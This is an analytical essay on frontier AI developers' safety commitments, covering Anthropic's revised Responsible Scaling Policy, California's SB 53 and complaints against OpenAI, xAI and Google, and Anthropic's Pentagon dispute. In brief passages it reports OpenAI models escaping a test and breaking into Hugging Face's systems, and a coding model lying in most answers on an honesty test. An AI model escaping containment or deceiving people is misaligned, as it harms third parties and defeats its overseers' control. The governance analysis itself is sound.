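Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause costs $2 billion and exposure costs $10 billion. If exposure is certain, the company reports a crossing once it thinks the chance of one is above 20%. If the chance of exposure is one half, the cut-off rises to 40%. If it is one in five, the cut-off reaches 100%, and the company will never report a crossing while any doubt remains. Outsiders who hear that a model is below the threshold learn only that the company's estimate of the chance of a crossing is below the cut-off. A more expensive pause raises the cut-off and so makes the reassurance less informative. Honest staff can resist this pressure, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

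The pressure can most easily influence a company's judgement when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is here. Anthropic's models do too well on quick biology tests for the company to show that they are safe, but those tests are not enough to show that the models are dangerous. Nine months after activating ASL-3, and despite funding a large randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. It admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

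Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals, but would not in itself have forced a pause. Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on that risk. Still, the timing looks suspicious, and readers could not tell whether Anthropic had made a close judgement honestly or for convenience.

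The problem has two possible remedies in this model. The company can reduce K, so that an unwelcome finding does it less harm, or outsiders can raise d by checking the finding. Version 3.0 largely adopted the first remedy and made a limited start on the second.

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's stated reason for the change is that one company cannot make AI safe alone. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Keeping the ASL-3 protections is in the first group. Security strong enough to stop well-resourced state hackers is now in the second. (Anthropic deals with its legal obligations in a separate document.)

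Anthropic has kept a conditional form of the pause. If it has a model that can dramatically accelerate research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In practice, the condition could apply only if Anthropic knew a good deal about its rivals' unreleased models.

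Risk Reports are the largest addition. Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish an assessment of the danger its models pose, including some models that it uses only internally. It promises to acknowledge significant risks even when rivals' models pose them too. Karnofsky argues that it is easier to be honest about such risks when an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggers a pause.

Anthropic could have published such reports without dropping the promise. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), including Karnofsky, released a pilot report on misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend), along with an independent review by METR. Karnofsky replies that under the old policy, the people writing each report would have faced constant pressure to conclude that the models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards were adequate. The pilot doesn't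 settle the matter, because Anthropic had not yet reached the relevant threshold and a frank answer would have had few consequences for the company.

The second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals that are supposed to be ambitious but achievable. The roadmap is a test of whether the risk of embarrassment still motivates the company without the threat of a pause, and the early evidence is mixed. One goal was to start unusually ambitious security projects. Anthropic reported on 2 April that it had done so, but starting a project is easy. Another was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders who compete for its rewards combined. In its archive of *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic records reaching this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This is a better goal because the outsiders' results set the standard,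 although Anthropic made the comparison itself.

External review is the weakest of the new commitments. Anthropic must arrange a review when it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out information a reader would need. Since April it must also arrange one whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors, requests it, but that review may be private. Karnofsky, defending the narrower rule of February, argued that almost nobody has experience of such reviews, and that a company would struggle to rebut an unfair reviewer without revealing secrets. He hopes that the prospect of a later obligation will push Anthropic to practise now. Williams and Freund point out that without such a review, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

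Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, and on 2 December 2026 it still listed version 3.4 as current.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the implied unilateral pause; adds Risk Reports, the Roadmap and conditional external review |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated research; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
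| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated research; requires marks where the public report omits material; guarantees the unredacted report to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance |

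Some of these changes make checking easier and one makes it harder. Marking where text was omitted shows outsiders how much they are missing. Giving the full report to fewer employees means fewer people could notice if the public version were misleading.

### Whether to punish a revised promise

Many people outside Anthropic regard the change as a broken promise. Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to its thresholds. Most of them dismissed his objection that nobody could achieve security against state hackers in time. Other critics said that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in that but had seen few specific examples. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom Habryka cites, answered that he had said only that the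 policy made clear when Anthropic would pause, not that those conditions would never change.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that the promise was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. But he asks outsiders to judge each revision on its merits, because treating every loosening as dishonourable will make companies afraid to admit mistakes and reluctant to fix policies that don't work. He says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious first version if he had expected this attitude.

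The right to revise is a weaker defence than it first appears. Nearly every voluntary policy includes one, so readers could infer little from it about how likely Anthropic was to revise the policy. They had to rely on what employees said and on how prominently the company featured the pause in its own description. Habryka notes that Karnofsky himself had been consistent about what the policy meant, which suggests that Anthropic let several interpretations circulate. The strictest interpretation helped Anthropic most with people who worried about catastrophe.

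Karnofsky's position also contains a tension. He credits the old policy's success to the embarrassment Anthropic would have suffered by missing a public goal. But if outsiders had no presumption against revisions, a company about to miss a goal could rewrite it and suffer much less. Karnofsky does say that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons. But outsiders often cannot tell good reasons from bad ones, for the same reason that they cannot judge the safety work itself, so it is reasonable for them to have a presumption against loosening.

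A fixed penalty for any revision would be a mistake. If outsiders penalise an open withdrawal as heavily as a quiet breach, a company that expects to break its promise has no reason to warn them. Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which on its own reasoning would have put less careful developers in the lead. It could have kept the promise and used the exception to avoid pausing, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the total risk. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered something else. They prefer the third option, although their first reaction to the revision was rather negative.

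It therefore makes sense to judge Anthropic's candour and reliability separately. The company deserves some credit for announcing the change, explaining it at length and admitting that it had left a false impression. But it deserves less trust the next time it describes what it will do under pressure, and so do other developers that make similar promises. Giving its promises less weight puts Anthropic at some disadvantage, but readers would be careless not to do so.

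In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts more weight on keeping promises. He would like companies to honour a threshold even when they are sure that crossing it would be harmless in a particular case, because people rushing to release a model are good at finding excuses. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, since otherwise nobody would dare to make strict ones. But he thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to relax a rule than they do now, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold, and should be willing to make real sacrifices.

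Anthropic has so far suffered few consequences that outsiders can see. Some people lost trust in it, but it still had the highest score in the AI Safety Index a few months later and went on to prepare a public share offering. The promise therefore turned out to be a weak costly signal. Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use the withdrawal as an excuse. Other leading companies have indeed weakened their pledges to pause, though it is hard to know how much Anthropic's example influenced them.

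Williams and Freund add a test that does not depend on the old promise. If Anthropic really believes that only collective action can keep the risk low, it should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has taken some steps in this direction. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in its October Roadmap the company promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development. In November, Amodei (2026) published proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Making proposals is much easier than pausing, so their value as evidence depends on whether Anthropic supports laws that would constrain it.

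### A threshold crossed without a pause

In November 2026 Anthropic reached the kind of finding that Karnofsky had worried about. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the wording in successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. Anthropic wrote on 2 November that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for automated research, and on 10 November that it had met it. The current threshold requires AI capabilities to be improving, or about to improve, at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. It did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold.

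Under the old policy, a similar finding would have called for safeguards that Karnofsky thought impossible without a pause. The new policy instead calls for security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, systematic tests of the models' behaviour and public reports on all of these. Anthropic based the finding on forecasts and announced it before its current models had made it unavoidable. This is what one would expect if a company reports risks more frankly when doing so commits it to less.

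However, Anthropic had other reasons to report it. A company selling shares can be sued if it leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, and investors may be attracted to a company whose research is speeding up. A finding that once threatened to stop Anthropic's business may now help it sell shares, which could distort assessments in the opposite direction. The declaration is therefore only modest evidence that the revision made Anthropic more honest.

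Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Penalising the racing is legitimate, but other companies may learn from the criticism to keep quiet about how fast their own research is accelerating.

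Outside reviewers had already nearly reached the same finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in the private version that it was 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. The exact definition matters a great deal when a result is this close, and Anthropic had revised it on 8 July, a week before the date the report covers.

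Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold, or find another way around it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. This time Anthropic declared the threshold met instead of moving it again. But by then a crossing no longer required Anthropic to stop, so the episode is a weak test of what it would do under that requirement.

### Whether outsiders can compare Risk Reports

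Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the new policy forces Anthropic to write good reports. He relies on reputation instead, because outsiders can compare what companies publish, and a thorough report from one puts pressure on the rest. This works only if other companies publish similar reports and readers can tell which company is managing its risks better. In March 2026, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company gave a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

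Anthropic's two reports, from February and August, show how hard the comparison would be. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its February verdict on chemical and biological weapons after discovering that, for eleven months, its classifiers had not screened its contractors' conversations with the models (Constantin, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026).

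The February verdict had been too favourable because Anthropic did not know about the gap. A rival that never checked its own classifiers could sincerely report a lower risk than Anthropic, and a reader comparing the two ratings would prefer the worse company.

Readers' reactions to the disclosure also varied. The headline on Constantin's article accurately presents it as a failure. Mowshowitz read all 186 pages and thought moderately better of Anthropic afterwards. He had been sceptical of the reports, but he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. He also learned that Anthropic had an internal-only model, probably the best in the world, which scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for its released Mythos 5. Candour can improve a company's reputation with readers like him, but few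 customers or job applicants will read 186 pages.

Expert reviewers can find things that even careful readers of the public version would miss, and can distinguish a sound conclusion from a weak argument for it. METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research and agreed that the risk was very low, but concluded that the report did not give enough evidence for this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

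For the August report, METR had extensive private data, but Anthropic could redact non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to its findings. This protects readers from being misled by undisclosed redactions, but it doesn't let them check the reasoning. Zinner notes that the withheld material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic based its November declaration on.

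Even complete reports would not be comparable across companies. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether its models could replace its own research staff at a competitive cost, or whether progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. Two companies with identical models could reach opposite conclusions because one has a larger staff or progressed faster before AI helped much. Anthropic has also changed two of its thresholds since February, so comparing its own reports over time requires care.

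A more promising format is for one assessor to put the same questions to several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did this for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Over a single month, it examined the risk from misaligned AI agents that the companies use internally. It was a pilot covering only one kind of danger, and the companies chose to take part. But a common assessor removes the differences in definitions and baselines that make the companies' own ratings hard to compare.

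For now, outsiders can reasonably reward a company for publishing a detailed report, letting a critical reviewer see the private version and correcting its past errors. They should not reward it for rating its own risk as low. Reputation can encourage openness, but it is a poor guide to which company is safest until the same assessor regularly reviews several of them.

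## California's SB 53 and penalties for breaking self-written rules

Anthropic lost little when it withdrew its voluntary promise to pause. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) has allowed California to fine a large AI developer that breaks its own published safety framework. The law leaves nearly all of the framework's content to the company, so it tests whether legal penalties make promises more reliable when companies choose what to promise.

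### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses internally. The Act sets no capability thresholds and prescribes no safeguards, so a company with a lenient approach can comply by describing it accurately and following it.

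A company can change its framework whenever it likes. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve either. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments under the framework, their results and how far outsiders were involved.

SB 53 separately prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could also break the rule by falsely claiming to follow a purely voluntary safety policy that is not part of its framework.

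The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and the same maximum applies to failing to report serious incidents. Only the attorney general can sue, so a watchdog or a competitor can only complain. The penalty section has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a missing safeguard counts once or once for each model. Two amendments listed in a committee analysis for the California State Assembly softened the bill by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and adding the good-faith exemption.

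### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI treated a new coding model as its first to reach "High" capability in cybersecurity in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February. A model at this level can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important vulnerabilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but could not rule it out. According to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that the rating required safeguards OpenAI had not put in place.

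The disputed clause is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column lists the safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity. These include safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. OpenAI requires them "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use by its own staff. The column contains no condition about autonomy, so the Midas Project reads the High rating as enough to require them.

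OpenAI bases its reading on the neighbouring column of risks, where it lists the danger that a model could get round the company's own controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had recently realised the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had the necessary autonomy.

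The text gives some support to both readings. The heading of the safeguards column calls them "risk-specific", which suggests that each one matches a risk in the next column, and the only risk there that misalignment safeguards would address is the one that mentions autonomy. But a second table in the framework appears to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating, so the cybersecurity clause would add little if it also depended on autonomy.

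*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentator's summary from April 2025, before the dispute began, lists misalignment safeguards among the requirements for a model rated High in cybersecurity, but adds the word "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the clause unambiguous. The Midas Project seems to have the better argument about the wording, though the earlier "probably" suggests that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity for the dispute.

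Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and its evidence was thin. It admitted that it had no robust test of this ability and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The system card reports that US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI assumed the model was capable in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy, where a finding would have required more safeguards.

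Much of the evidence against OpenAI came from its own disclosures. It said that it checked its models' internal activity only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. If the Midas Project's reading is right, this is close to admitting a breach. A company that had described its monitoring only in general terms would have been harder to accuse.

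### What has happened since

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced any finding or penalty over the complaint since. The office served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But the formal investigation it describes concerns a later incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

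That incident revived the argument about the same clause. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for internal use. Those safeguards might not have prevented the incident, but the dispute is no longer only about how to read a table. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

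The Midas Project made a simpler allegation in September. In May, OpenAI had published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal obligations. In it, the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the reports on the major models OpenAI had released since then, including GPT-6 Astra.

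OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework, under which it did publish assessments, was the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. It would then have kept its promise to assess the models, but might not have given the public the summary of results that SB 53 requires.

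### xAI, Google and Anthropic

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the Midas Project's findings about three other developers. xAI's rule was the clearest. In August 2025 the company promised to deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%.

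xAI argued that the model was less capable of causing harm than its larger Grok 4, and that the score was not a serious concern because people would use the model for coding rather than as a general assistant. *xAI’s new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the watchdog AI Lab Watch, replies that the threshold had no exception for coding models. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater risk when a model acts on a computer than when it chats. SB 53 did not yet apply, so xAI could not be fined for this. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported on it in the week the governor signed the law.

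The same release would probably be an easy case for the attorney general today. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), written to comply with SB 53, keeps the threshold and still makes no exception for coding. But keeping to the threshold would be poor evidence of safety. In one MASK question, a model playing a zoo's marketing assistant is asked whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. AI Lab Watch argues that lying in such a role has little to do with whether a model would pursue dangerous goals of its own. Evasive answers also do not count as lies, so a model could meet the threshold by dodging more questions. Grok 2, an older model, lied 63% of the time and was honest only 14% of the time, leaving 23% of its answers neither honest nor lies.

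Google's case is about when a model has changed enough to need new tests. On 12 February 2026 the company released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised to run new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done further evaluations and that they supported the release.

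Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days after that update, with a separate safety report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which is plausible but unproven, since longer reasoning can also raise scores. If Google did run further evaluations, its failure was not publishing them promptly. SB 53 offers limited help here, because each company describes in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

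Anthropic's case does not involve a breach. The company had endorsed SB 53 and listed public accountability for framework commitments among the bill's requirements, but it did not use its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply. Instead, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that this made Anthropic the first major developer to explain how it would meet the law. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner because it defines levels of risk without binding the company to particular safeguards at each level.

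Anthropic says the document covers its safeguards, its protection of models against theft and its response to incidents, and that much of it evolved from practices it had followed for years. This is compatible with Gallagher's criticism, because a company can describe its practices accurately without promising to continue them. Two months later Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. SB 53 would not have prevented this even if the promise had been in the legal document, because Anthropic published the change and its reasons on the same day. Having the promise in a separate document would have mattered if Anthropic had reached a threshold while the promise was in force and had not paused.

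A company may not be able to limit its legal exposure in this way. The Act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them, so the attorney general could argue that a detailed voluntary policy also counts. Until a court decides, the best protection against companies misusing the two documents is the truthfulness rule, which applies to claims about either.

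### How large the penalty is

The maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that must publish a framework, and far less for the leading developers. Gallagher reported in spring 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, the fine is 0.005% of annual revenue, or about 26 minutes' revenue. The $10 million maximum in the earlier version of the bill would have been less than four and a half hours' revenue. Either fine would also be negligible for OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion at the time.

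Keeping a promise could cost a company more than the maximum fine for breaking it. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $385 million a week. If delaying a release by a week to finish some tests cost it 1% of that, it would lose nearly $4 million, almost four times the maximum fine for one violation. Several violations would raise the total fine, but the attorney general would first have to detect them and win in court.

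Besides the fine, a lawsuit could expose internal documents, and a finding that a company broke a safety law could worry customers, recruits and investors. The resulting losses could easily exceed $1 million. The threat of these losses depends on the attorney general bringing cases, or at least on people believing that he will, so a long silence after a credible complaint weakens it.

### Why vaguer promises are safer

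When companies write their own rules, raising the fine for breaking them can discourage companies from making promises. Suppose, with invented figures, that a promise to have outsiders test every new model earns a company goodwill worth $2 million a year. The company expects a 20% chance of breaking the promise in any year, and a 50% chance of being fined if it does. A $1 million fine would then cost it $100,000 a year on average, and the promise would be worth making. A $50 million fine would cost it $5 million a year on average, which is more than the goodwill is worth, so the company would be better off not making the promise.

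The company could reduce this by taking more care, but it will spend at most $2 million a year on extra care and expected fines combined. If keeping the promise costs more than that, the company can change "will" to "may" and give up the goodwill. The value of the promise to the company therefore limits how much extra care a fine can make it take. If outsiders cannot tell a firm promise from a vague one, a firm promise earns no extra goodwill, and even a small fine gives the company a reason to be vague.

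The law limits vagueness a little. A company must cover all ten subjects and publicly justify any material change to its framework, so critics can compare the new version with the old one. But a company can still cover a subject in words that commit it to very little. In its framework for SB 53, xAI wrote that it "may" revise its list of benchmarks, "may" publish certain kinds of information and "may" change its approach from the one it describes.

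SB 53 is not responsible for all of this. Stelling and colleagues found similar wording in frameworks from before the law applied, and commercial pressure alone could explain much of it. OpenAI's legal document also went further than its voluntary one in at least one respect, by adding loss of control as a category, and that addition became the basis of a complaint. Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, a cautious lawyer at another company could conclude that OpenAI should have promised less.

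Publishing unfavourable results carries a similar risk. xAI published its 71.9% score, which is how critics knew it had missed its threshold. SB 53 requires summaries of test results and forbids misleading ones, so a company cannot safely hide a bad score from a test it has run under its framework, but it can still leave the test out of the framework.

### Who should write the standards

Minimum standards would remove some of this freedom, since a company could not avoid a fine by deleting a promise the law required. The AI policy analyst Dean Ball opposes writing such standards into statute. As Gallagher summarises his argument, the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know which standards are best, so leaving them to technologists is arguably a strength of SB 53.

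The cases above give Ball some support. OpenAI rated a model High in cybersecurity for the first time in February 2026, and by September it had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest level. A legislature could easily take longer than that to amend a statute. xAI's honesty threshold also shows how a precise rule can focus companies on a poor measure. If California had written that threshold into law in 2025, every developer would now have to meet it, and companies might have diverted effort from more useful work to do so.

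Gallagher accepts that legislators probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but argues that the companies shouldn't either. Her model is American accounting, where a specialist non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules under the supervision of a federal regulator and can revise them without a new statute. A similar board would answer Ball's point about speed better than his point about knowledge, because it would still have to decide what counts as adequate protection when the science is unsettled. It would also have to recruit from a small pool of experts, many of whom work for the companies.

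A more modest reform would let developers decide what to promise but regulate what each promise must include. For each danger, a company might have to name the test it will run, the result that will trigger a response, the response itself and the person responsible for the decision. It could still set a weak threshold, as xAI did, but outsiders could see that it was weak and compare it with other companies' thresholds. Before releasing a model that reached its cybersecurity trigger, OpenAI would have had to settle whether autonomy was part of that trigger.

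## Refused contracts and withheld models as evidence of seriousness

Companies that write their own safety rules can make promises that demand little of them, so outsiders may learn more from what a company gives up. Two frontier AI developers publicly made such sacrifices in 2026. Anthropic lost its work for the US military because it would not accept a contract term. OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. Whether either act is good evidence that the company takes risk seriously depends on what it expected to lose and what else it stood to gain.

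### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

Much of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic let military customers use Claude for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

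In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended these by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, and cut it off from other agencies and contractors. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models without the bans. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

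About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic, and he designated Anthropic a risk on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official whose memorandum justified the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, White House officials were discussing with Anthropic how they might work together on its new Mythos model.

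Hegseth had used two laws, which put the case before two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to.

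The courts disagreed about what the government had punished. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic's public stance, since the Pentagon had tolerated the bans for two years and raised no security concern until newspapers reported the dispute. The appeals court held that the government had punished Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

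Other developers will learn to keep their objections private if Lin is right, or not to have such restrictions if the appeals court is right, and neither lesson encourages candour. Judge Henderson, who dissented in Washington, wrote that Congress had not meant the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". A developer that accepted the Pentagon's term and secretly trained its model to avoid certain work would be much closer to a saboteur, but harder to catch.

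### What the refusal cost

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.5% of the $20 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was approaching that spring. The threat to its other business was much larger. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

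Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions, Reuters reports. This is a litigant's own estimate, and large losses help its case. Lin's injunction had also stopped the broadest measures within a month. But the appeals court saw a smaller harm when it declined to suspend the designation in April, describing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

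Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic suffered a real loss without relying on the company's figures. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified work to other suppliers. After the appeals ruling, lawyers writing in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

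There is less evidence of any reward. In San Francisco, 38 people working in AI filed a brief warning that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about AI risks. Employees of OpenAI and Google also backed Anthropic in the appeals case, in a personal capacity. Anthropic might like to recruit such people, so the refusal may well have helped it hire, though signing a brief is much easier than changing jobs. The evidence about customers is one-sided because Anthropic had good reason to tell the courts about business it had lost, but not about any it had gained.

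### Whether a less serious company would have refused

Anthropic's rivals accepted similar terms, which is the best evidence that refusing was not simply good business. A week before the deadline, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that a senior official was confident OpenAI and Google would agree, though people familiar with the talks were less sure. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline. In May the German broadcaster DW counted seven companies with agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* added Oracle to the list and reported that the agreed purpose was "lawful operational use". Anthropic's refusal therefore probably did little to limit what the military could do with AI.

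According to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI allowed its systems to be used for any lawful purpose but said it would uphold its safety principles by building in technical guardrails. The newspaper pointed out that such guardrails do not always work, and Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. But Anthropic could not have enforced its bans either, because they were only contract terms and the company had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude. Even if the Pentagon had accepted the bans, outsiders could not have checked whether it was keeping to them.

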